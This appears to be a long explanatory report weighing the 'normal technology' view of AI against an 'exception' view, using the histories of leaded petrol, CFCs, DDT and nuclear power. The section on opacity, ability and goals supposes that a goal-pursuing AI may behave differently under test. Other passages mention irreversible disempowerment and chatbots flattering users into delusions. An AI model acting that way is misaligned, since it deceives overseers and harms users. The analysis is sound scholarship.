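# Is AI a technology like any other, or one whose decisions people can no longer inspect or match?

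## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that ordinarily takes human thought, such as translating, diagnosing illness or writing software. Researchers disagree about what kind of danger it poses. Some regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy comes to use, like steam power, electricity and computing. Such technologies have killed and injured many people, and societies brought the damage partly under control with laws, inspectors, courts and better engineering. The *normal-technology view*, whose best-known statement is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), holds that societies can do the same with AI. Other researchers think AI may break this pattern, because people may become unable to follow an AI system's decisions or to match them. Their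 position has no settled name, so this report calls it the *exception view*.

### The two arguments

The normal-technology argument rests on a track record:

1. Earlier technologies carried grave risks.
2. Institutions contained those risks, often late and seldom completely.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made containment possible.
4. Institutions can therefore contain the risks of AI.

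Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reviews technologies from writing to the internet and finds none that permanently escaped governance by norms and institutions. Even nuclear weapons, which have threatened civilisation since 1945, left most people living ordinary lives under deterrence and treaties. But if an earlier technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to review the record, so the absence of such a case is weaker evidence than it seems.

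The exception argument goes after the resemblance:

1. Institutions contained earlier hazards because people understood the hazard better than the hazard understood anything. A pesticide does not learn where the inspectors look.
2. AI systems may come to outperform people at the intellectual work that containment requires: predicting what a hazard will do, noticing that something has gone wrong, devising a remedy.
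3. People may also be unable to inspect how such a system reaches its decisions, and then they cannot make up for lesser ability by reading its workings.
4. The record of earlier containment is therefore a poor guide to AI.

The conclusion is only that past success should reassure us less, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of disaster. A defender of the normal-technology view can accept it and look for reassurance elsewhere, or can deny that understanding explains the earlier successes. Liability law, for instance, makes a firm pay for a bad result whether or not anyone can explain the cause. The argument also rests on two possibilities, each marked by the word "may", and its strength depends on how likely they are.

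Makrehchi does not choose between the two views. He expects that familiar means can govern most uses of AI, but that a few uses will carry risks like those of nuclear technology. He thinks AI is harder to govern than nuclear fission because fission needs rare materials and complex plants, while a released AI model costs very little to copy.

### How developers build an AI system

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A tax program applies a certain rate because someone typed it in, and an auditor can find that line of code. The systems in this debate work differently, as an early checkers (draughts) program shows.

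Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program in the 1950s that improved with play. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book he finished in 1963, explained the principle for general readers. At each turn the program gives every legal move a score. The score combines several features of the resulting position, each multiplied by a number, its weight:

score = (a × command of the board) + (b × mobility) + (c × number of pieces)

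The program then plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. A learning program reviews finished games and scores the weights themselves, favouring those that go with winning. It might begin with a, b and c in the ratio 9:4:4 and end with 10:3:2, a ratio that nobody chose and that the program calculated from the games.

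A neural network takes this much further. It is a large web of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. The weights start out more or less random. A training procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted answer, calculates which small change to each weight would shrink the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats these steps a vast number of times. Developers write the procedure, pick the examples and define the error, but the procedure finds the weights, and large networks have many billions of them. Each weight in Samuel's program had a name, such as mobility, whereas an engineer can print out every weight in a neural network and still not know what most of them contribute. This is called *opacity*, the degree to which people cannot tell why a system produced a given output.

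*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces recent rapid progress to work on such networks by Geoffrey Hinton and his students in 2012. It also notes the irony that the methods that succeeded are closer to Wiener's 1940s programme of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, than to the ideas of the researchers who launched AI as a field at Dartmouth College in 1956. Those researchers supposed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

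A *language model* is a neural network that developers train on text. It takes a passage and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Training raises the probability of the one that actually came next in the text. The model writes by repeating this process, with each new fragment added to the passage. Developers then train it further on sample answers, on people's ratings of its replies, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

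An *agent* is such a model combined with software that lets it act. The model's output names an action, such as a web search or a command to run a program. The software carries out the action and returns the result as new text, and the model continues from there until the task ends or somebody stops it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this autonomy as a matter of engineering and permissions, and does not assume that the machine is conscious. It also distinguishes the freedom an operator grants a system from how reliably the system uses it, since an unreliable agent may have wide permissions and a very capable one may work under close supervision.

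### Opacity, ability and goals

The view that AI is an exception among technologies combines at least three claims, though people often express it as the single idea that AI is too clever to control. Each claim can be true while the others are false.

*AI's workings are hard to inspect.* This can be true even of a system that performs poorly and has no goals of its own. For example, a small network that sorts photographs of moles might be less accurate than any dermatologist and do nothing but output a label, yet people might still be unable to explain how it chooses that label.

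If AI outperforms people at a task, that alone need not worry anyone who can check its answers or inspect its method. A pocket calculator, for example, outperforms everyone at long division, and its designers can explain every step.

*AI acts on goals.* Here, a system acts on a goal if it chooses actions for the outcome they lead to and changes course when something gets in the way. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds another route to its charging dock acts on a goal in a modest way, with readable code and very little ability. A system needs neither consciousness nor malice to do this. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise write that danger doesn't require hostility in the machine, since a badly specified objective or a careless operator can produce catastrophic behaviour.

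Each claim matters to containment for a different reason. Opacity makes it hard to find out why a system failed. Superior ability makes it hard to tell whether it failed, if the work is beyond the people judging it. A system with goals, unlike a pollutant, might respond to the safeguards around it. A system with all three properties would be especially hard to contain, because each problem gets in the way of solving the others. Overseers who are outperformed by a system would want to read its reasoning. If they can't read it, they would want to test its behaviour, but a system that pursues a goal may behave differently under test. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, however, so a benchmark on which a model beats mathematicians shows nothing about its goals.

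### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The worry is much older than the technology. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in the 1860s that machines would out-evolve people and rule over them, as Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* recounts. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected thinking machines to surpass human powers and at some point take control. Unlike Butler and Turing, Wiener could point to a machine that had already beaten its maker at something.

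In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture given in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He was disputing the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, from which people concluded that its makers could always step in. He allowed that people might, in principle, come to understand any machine they build, but doubted that they would understand it in time. A machine can finish its task before its makers have worked out what it is doing, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

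Wiener's evidence came from checkers. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, learning programs were markedly better at the game than the person who had programmed them. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel's technical paper behind the claim, gives the figure as 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. Wiener concluded from such programs that automatic methods deprive the designer of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

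Wiener then discussed the purposes people give machines. A bottle factory programmed to maximise production may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games may score a win that destroys the country if the rules of the game leave out what the country cares about. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

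All three claims appear here, with unequal support. The checkers result is evidence of superior ability, but only in one game. It is also less dramatic than it looks because, as Wiener himself added in *God and Golem*, Samuel was no expert at checkers and began to beat his program again after a little instruction and practice. Regaining the lead through study is roughly how the normal-technology view expects people to cope.

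Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, except for occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (extracts reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. He thought anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is also an illusion.

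How far Samuel's argument succeeds depends on what counts as putting something into a program. By his own account, he gave his program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features whose correct weights he did not know. He also supplied the method of learning, and the program found the weights. Wiener replied in *God and Golem* that the designer had in one sense built in the machine's intelligence but had not foreseen all the habits it would acquire, since he would then have had no trouble beating it. That seems right, but it does not refute Samuel's point about goals, because his program pursued no goal that he had not given it. Mendon-Plasek argues in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* that researchers in the early 1950s often justified machine learning by its apparent "originality", so not everyone saw surprise as a defect.

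Two decades later, Samuel still disagreed with Wiener. In comments drafted for a mathematician who had sent him Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described the later Wiener as having "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation." He judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified, though he conceded that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information. He objected above all to blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener might have agreed with some of that. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he was asked whether computers could get the upper hand. He said the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness" among people who did not understand what machines can and cannot do.

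The statistician I. J. Good believed that a machine would eventually simulate every human intellectual activity, according to *A Eulogy for Jack Good* (2009). In 1965 he argued that a machine better than any person at all such activities could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Such a machine is now called a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some authors reject the concept as incoherent.

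### Ordinary harm, large-scale harm and irreversible catastrophe

People on the two sides can use the word "risk" for different things without noticing. *Ordinary harm*, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfair hiring decision, affects particular people or firms and leaves everyone else able to put it right. *Large-scale harm* affects a great many people at once, as a long failure of the electricity grid would, and recovery may take years. *Irreversible catastrophe* makes recovery impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three forms of it: human extinction, a collapse after which the survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have no realistic means of changing the direction their civilisation takes.

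The number of deaths does not settle which level an event belongs to. Two disasters might kill equally many people and have quite different sequels, if one of them spares the knowledge and organisation needed to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation in a formula:

P(irreversible outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(irreversible outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three irreversible outcomes, given that a civilisation-scale catastrophe has happened. They offer no estimates, but invented numbers show how much Q matters. Suppose both sides put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent. The first term is then 0.1 per cent if Q is 99 per cent, and 2 per cent, twenty times as much, if Q is 80 per cent. Two people could agree about every accident AI is likely to cause and still reach very different estimates, because one has more trust in society's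 *resilience*, its capacity to withstand harm and recover.

Much of the evidence in this dispute therefore bears on only one level of it. Success in reducing accidents and pollution shows that societies learn from harms they survive, but it is little evidence about a harm that allows no second attempt. Likewise, a chatbot's bad advice is no evidence that AI could end civilisation, because each step from a local failure to a permanent one needs its own argument. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) firmly supports the exception view and likens some of its opponents to deniers of climate change. He calls denying the risk from existing AI pure denialism. He calls doubt about superintelligence scepticism, since the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not yet exist, but he still thinks that ignoring a possible existential risk is as great a mistake as anyone can make.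 He compares gradual AI progress to ordinary global warming, and a sudden leap to superintelligence to a rise of 100 degrees in a week. The comparison shows why speed would matter but gives no reason to expect the leap.

The last term of the formula covers outcomes that can arrive without an obvious disaster. People might hand one decision after another to machines, each time for a sensible reason, until the institutions that let them object or reverse course had withered. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the word "permanent" for the case in which people can no longer take the decisions back, so delegation alone does not qualify.

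## How did pollution, pesticides and nuclear power do harm, and how far was it contained?

The argument that AI is a normal technology depends on the claim that institutions contained earlier hazards. The largest collection of evidence on this is the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. In most of its cases, somebody warned of a danger and nobody acted, which the agency calls a false negative.

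### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, wasting power and damaging the engine. People had known since Roman times that lead is a poison. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology privately warned the company of the danger about two years before the public heard of it. The US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might seriously endanger health. Thomas Midgley, who ran the laboratory, answered that the company had thought hard about the problem but had no experimental data. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

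In October 1924, workers who made the lead additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. At a federal conference the following May, the manufacturers argued that they had no substitute, but Kovarik shows from their own papers that they knew of several. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced engine knock, and other countries already ran cars on alcohol blends. Lead was cheaper, and General Motors stood to profit on every gallon.

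The conference led to a committee of six medical experts, who had a few months to study workers in garages and filling stations. They reported in January 1926 that they saw "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked for the research to continue. Independent research then stalled for about 40 years. Most of what scientists knew about lead in people came from Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, the firm that sold the additive. Kehoe held that everyone naturally carries some lead and that it does no harm below a threshold. He put the threshold for children at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood, six times the level US health officials later counted as elevated.

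In an April 1925 speech, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed it. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech.

The geochemist Clair Patterson upset Kehoe's theory by showing that Kehoe had mistaken a contaminated population for a normal one. Patterson was trying to date the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair spoiled his samples. He built a clean laboratory, which let him compare modern lead levels with those from before industry. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times the natural amount.

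It took more than Patterson's measurements to produce a rule. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting that rule as newly hired staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Before 1970, they write, no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from environmental hazards. Their first proposal tied lead in the air to lead in the blood, and the industry attacked the evidence for that link, which was thin. Bridbord and Hanson then rewrote the case to focus on lead in roadside dirt and dust, which children swallow. They also relied on the agency's view that the Clean Air Act allowed prudent action without irrefutable proof of harm. An environmental group sued, and the court gave the agency 30 days to decide.

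EPA (1973) announced a rule that lowered the average lead content of petrol in steps to 0.6 grams per gallon by 1978. The agency estimated the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Industry witnesses had feared that as many as 50 refineries would close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one that did, supposedly because of the rule. Limits on other pollutants also helped a great deal. New cars needed catalytic converters to meet them, and lead ruins a converter, so refiners had to supply unleaded petrol anyway.

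EPA (1985) cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by another 90 per cent from 1986, and the United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996, though EPA (1996) still allowed it for aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and boats. The share of American children aged one to five with elevated blood lead fell by 98 per cent between the late 1970s and about 2000. Poorer countries took much longer to stop using leaded petrol. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began its campaign, and that Algeria became the last to stop selling it, in July 2021. UNEP cites an estimate that the ban prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, notes that it took two years to put lead into petrol and about 60 to remove it.

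### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. Unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced, CFCs did not burn or poison people, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* treats CFCs as a repeat of the mistake made with lead, because society again adopted a promising product without considering its possible consequences. But there was much less warning with CFCs, because they are safe to breathe at ordinary concentrations and cause harm many kilometres up in the atmosphere.

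In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the mechanism in a paper in *Nature*. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift up over years to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

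This was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any loss. Even so, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole. The treaty at first required countries only to halve their CFC use, but it also provided for regular reviews of the science, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a full phase-out. The treaty was easier to enforce than a rule aimed at millions of users because only a few firms made CFCs and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

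The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013) repeats a UN estimate that action on CFCs avoids 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Those figures come from models of a world without the Montreal Protocol, because avoided cases can't be counted directly. Damage to the ozone layer outlasts the emissions, since some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. Many of the substitutes for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

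### DDT and the registration of pesticides

The insecticide DDT came into wide use in the 1940s, first against malaria and then against farm pests. It breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat, so animals store much of the DDT they eat. A predator takes in what all its prey have stored, so the concentration rises at each step of the food chain. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson described Clear Lake in California, where local authorities had used DDD, a close relative of DDT, against gnats. Tests of the water alone would have made the lake seem safe, because it held only about 0.02 parts per million of DDD. The fat of dead grebes, which eat the lake's fish, held 1,600 parts per million, or 80,000 times as much.

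Biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service warned about DDT's effect on wildlife as early as 1945, but Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* brought the issue to the public. President Kennedy had his science advisers look into her claims. The EPA ended nearly all American uses of DDT in 1972. By then, DDT had become less useful to farmers because insects had developed resistance to it. The European Environment Agency credits the public response to the book with bringing about broader environmental institutions and laws.

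Congress also rewrote pesticide law in 1972. Manufacturers already had to register a product before selling it, but regulators mostly checked that the label was honest and the product worked. Under the new law, the manufacturer submits safety tests, and the EPA must find that the pesticide, used as directed, will not do unreasonable damage to people or the environment. The registration covers particular crops and doses, and the agency can withdraw it. This moved the burden of proof to the seller, so regulators no longer had to wait for evidence of harm before keeping a pesticide off the market.

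How well pesticide registration protects people depends on how officials use the test results. DBCP, a pesticide against worms that attack pineapples and bananas, went on sale in the United States in 1955. By 1961, the European Environment Agency recounts, laboratory experiments had shown that it shrank the testicles of rodents and damaged their sperm. US officials still approved it as a fumigant in 1964. In 1977, 16 years after the rodent findings, men at a production plant compared notes and noticed that they were unable to father children. A government study then found that many of them had few sperm or none. American factories tightened their controls, but plantations in Latin America, Africa and the Philippines went on spraying it.

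DDT has not disappeared. The European Environment Agency reported in 2013 that the World Health Organization (WHO) still recommended spraying it on the inside walls of houses against malarial mosquitoes, and that countries used more than 5,000 tonnes a year against insects that carry disease. An international treaty permits this use. Regulators have kept the use that saves the most lives and stopped the one that spread DDT across the countryside, which is probably better than a complete ban or no ban.

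### Nuclear power

Regulation of nuclear power came before the industry. The United States has required a licence for civilian reactors since 1954, three years before its first full-scale civilian plant began supplying electricity. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines are all regulated in the same way. A government agency decides how much risk is acceptable, the developer must show that the product meets that level, and inspectors check at the start and again later.

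The main hazard is heat. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after operators shut a reactor down, and without cooling it melts and may release radioactive material. Engineers estimate the danger with *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the safeguards meant to stop it, and add up the results:

frequency of core damage = sum over all starting events of (frequency of the event × probability that every safeguard fails)

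In an invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 10,000, and the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. But if a flood knocks out the outside supply and both generators together once in 1,000 years, the plant loses all power at least that often. Engineers who left out the flood would underestimate the frequency about a hundredfold, even with correct arithmetic. Norman Rasmussen led the first full study to use this kind of calculation for the US government in 1975, and regulators took the method more seriously after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

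In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the reactors shut down as designed. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. In 2002 a Japanese government panel had warned that a great tsunami earthquake could strike off that coast. In 2008 the plant's operator calculated from the panel's work that a wave could reach more than 15 metres, but it asked for further study instead of building higher defences. In 2013 Japan's new nuclear regulator required plants to protect against the largest plausible tsunami. The government has attributed one death to the radiation, while the evacuation and its hardships led to more than 2,000 deaths.

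The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 began with a safety test. The reactor was unstable at low power, and its control rods had graphite tips that briefly increased the reaction as the rods went in. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded. Soviet specialists had observed the flaw in the rods in 1983, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was. About 30 people died within months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, which was treatable in most cases. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that the radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. The scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths across Europe and beyond.

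Even if the higher estimate is right, nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, puts coal at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution. It puts nuclear power at about 0.03, including Fukushima and only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so 60,000 deaths would raise the nuclear figure to about 0.6, still about one-fortieth of coal's. But an average over past accidents can't show how bad the next one could be, and it leaves out the land that people had to abandon.

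### How long it took

The table gives the gap between the first credible warning and the first binding national or international rule aimed at the hazard.

| Hazard | First credible warning | Binding rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol, United States | 1922, letters from scientists | 1973, EPA limits | 51 |
| DDT, United States | 1945, government biologists | 1972, EPA ban | 27 |
| DBCP, United States | 1961, animal experiments | 1977, emergency limit for workers | 16 |
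| CFCs, international | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Tsunami risk at Fukushima | 2002, government panel | 2013, new safety standards | 11 |
| Control rods at Chernobyl | 1983, reactor tests | 1986, orders to refit similar reactors | 3 |

Several of these delays depend on which warning and which rule are counted. The delay for DDT falls to 10 years if it is measured from *Silent Spring*, and the delay for CFCs falls to four if it is measured to the American spray-can ban. New York banned leaded petrol only two years after the first letters, but the ban lapsed. The two nuclear delays look short but are the least reassuring, because both rules came after the accident that the warning had described.

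### The present toll

A danger can be familiar, well understood and heavily regulated and still kill millions of people a year. *Pollution and health* (Fuller, Landrigan and colleagues, 2022) updated the findings of the *Lancet* medical journal's commission on pollution. According to Newswise's summary, pollution caused nine million deaths in 2019, one in six of all deaths worldwide and as many as in 2015. Fewer people died from the pollution that goes with extreme poverty, such as dirty water and smoke from indoor fires, but a rise in deaths from outdoor air pollution and toxic chemicals offset that decline.

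A draft of WHO's *Technical package on lead poisoning prevention* (2026) attributes about 3.5 million deaths a year to lead and puts the annual cost at $6 trillion, roughly 7 per cent of the world's output. This death toll is almost twice the 1.8 million that the *Lancet* update gave for all toxic chemicals, including lead. Exposure can hardly have risen so fast, so most of the difference probably comes from newer estimates of what lead does to the heart. WHO adds that lead affects up to 815 million children, one in three, and remains in cosmetics, cookware and spices. The world has ended the sale of leaded petrol for cars, which was its largest single source of lead pollution, but researchers now think lead is deadlier than they did when the campaign against leaded petrol began.

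Most deaths from pesticides are suicides, which Carson did not write about. Mew and colleagues estimated in 2017 that at least 110,000 people a year, most of them in poor farming regions, killed themselves by swallowing pesticides. A simple measure, banning the most poisonous products, works here too. Sri Lanka banned them one after another, and its suicide rate fell by about 70 per cent between 1995 and 2015. Many countries have not yet done the same.

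### What containment needed

The successes have several things in common. Researchers could measure the problem, as Patterson did with lead and Antarctic researchers did with ozone. People could also trace the harm to its cause, from dead grebes to a spray or from sterile men to one factory. Firms had a substitute or could develop one. And the damage built up slowly enough, or stayed local enough, that a society could be wrong for years and still have time to act.

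These conditions help but guarantee nothing. In 1925 American officials knew that the lead added to gasoline was poisonous, that workers had died and that several substitutes existed, but they did nothing for almost half a century. In the Japanese town of Minamata, doctors officially identified a crippling disease in 1956 and soon linked it to a chemical factory's waste, but the factory kept using the process that released the mercury responsible until 1968. The European Environment Agency reports that the company hindered research and the government put industrial growth ahead of health. Across its chapters on health hazards, the agency finds that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses were slow and sometimes obstructive.

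Part of the explanation is that, as CHE points out, the costs of acting come soon and fall on particular firms, which tend to exaggerate them, while the benefits arrive late and are spread across everyone. The standard of proof also matters. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that a product causes harm. The lead rule and the Montreal Protocol both went ahead on incomplete evidence because the law or the treaty allowed it.

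This history gives some support to each side of the AI dispute. Defenders of the normal-technology view can point out that regulators did not need to trust the manufacturers or fully understand how lead damages the brain. They needed only a limit on lead and a way to test petrol. The exception view gets some support from the role of measurement. Patterson could measure the lead in air directly in a clean laboratory. Only people concealed anything, and courts could order them to hand over documents and officials could question them under oath.

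### Chosen cases and survivors

An editor and advisers chose the European Environment Agency's cases, and the people who wrote them up had worked on the hazards for years, often on the side of those who gave the early warnings. The collection is good evidence of how warnings fail, but because the cases are not a random sample, it can't show how often that happens. In a review also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, Maynard complained about the first volume that we cannot know how often regulators "get things right". Their successes are hard to count because a drug that an agency refused to approve, for example, causes no scandal for historians to study.

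The second volume partly addresses this problem by examining 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. The critics were right in only four: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Most of the others were real risks, open questions or cases where no regulation had followed. This is good evidence against the claim that precaution is usually needless. But the volume does not count the dangers that regulators caught in time or the warnings they rightly ignored, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

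A deeper problem is that all these cases, like those in Makrehchi's review of past technologies, come from a civilisation that survived. Suppose people have adopted ten technologies, each with a probability p of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all ten is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 99 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent and 35 per cent if p is 10 per cent. An observer on another planet could treat our survival as some evidence that p is small, but people here would find a record of survival whatever the value of p. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow in 2010. Some philosophers reply that our own survival is evidence like any other, and the dispute is unsettled. On either view, ten technologies would be a small sample, and civilisation could easily have survived them all even if each carried a risk of several per cent.

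Near misses are a better guide because people survive to study them. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, described one in his Nobel lecture. Chemists could have made refrigerants and spray propellants with bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and Crutzen concluded that the world would then have had a worldwide, year-round ozone hole during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it. The inventors of CFCs chose chlorine without knowing anything about ozone chemistry. The Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of containment, and its success depended partly on that lucky choice.

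## Why do some researchers expect AI to follow the same course?

American regulators took 51 years to limit the lead in petrol. Whether they could take as long with AI depends partly on how fast it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, which gives people time to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025.

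They offer the title phrase as a description of today's AI as a tool under human control, a prediction that it will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully foresee, and a prescription that people should treat it as one. They think this requires neither drastic new policies nor a technical breakthrough. A reader can accept one part without the others, since AI might be an ordinary tool in 2025 and something else in 2035. They attach no probabilities to these claims. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and decline to look beyond it, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for factories but not for computers.

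The word "normal" misled some readers, and Narayanan and Kapoor answered them some months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They do not mean that AI is a minor invention, since their original essay compares it with electricity in its second sentence. They also consider its effects unpredictable. Hardly anyone foresaw the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to feed in some users, while many people predicted that AI would soon swing elections, which had not happened. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep rising fast. They therefore found it strange that interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed its users, and they write that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against their view either.

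This view is hard to test by watching new models, because it is compatible with both disappointing and impressive ones. Rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks would count against it, however, and the essay lists the adoption rate of new applications as a figure to keep tracking. In a footnote to the guide, the authors also concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

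### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

The part of the argument that concerns speed runs as follows:

1. A new AI method affects society only after it has passed through four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion.
2. At each stage, something outside the AI system limits how fast things can go.
3. A more capable system cannot remove those limits by being more capable.
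4. AI will therefore transform the economy over decades, however fast the methods improve.

Invention means a new method, and innovation means a product that uses it. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use the product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, and it may require firms, laws and customs to change. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example of each stage and a way to measure it. The last column of the table adds the limits from the essay.

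| Stage | Example | Measure | Claimed speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Cost of computing, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | Learning from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to change habits and learn the risks |
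| Diffusion | Software tailored closely to each user | Economic indicators | Time to reorganise firms and rewrite rules |

The limit on invention is the least certain, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would work without it. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields where more papers are published. AI researchers publish a great many papers. But a field can stick to one idea and still advance quickly if the idea is good.

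On innovation, these researchers contrast two systems that learned in similar ways. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve in a loop, in which better software lets the car drive in more realistic conditions, and the drives produce data for better software. That loop has taken more than two decades. Unlike a lost chess game, a crash may kill someone, so engineers can take only slightly more risk in each round than in the last.

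The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the world itself cannot impose a limit of decades, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. In its view, self-driving cars took so long because current AI needs far more data than a person does, and nobody has shown that it always will. This is a fair objection as far as learning is concerned, but it has less force against the time needed to prove that a car is safe. Americans suffer about one road death for every 80 million miles they drive, so a car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still have to cover an enormous number of miles to show that it was safer than human drivers.

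Narayanan and Kapoor add that benchmarks make innovation look easier than it is. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall of the law, which language models are good at. Preparing a court filing takes judgement, and two good lawyers may disagree about the right strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that, in general, the tasks that are easiest to score are the least like professional work.

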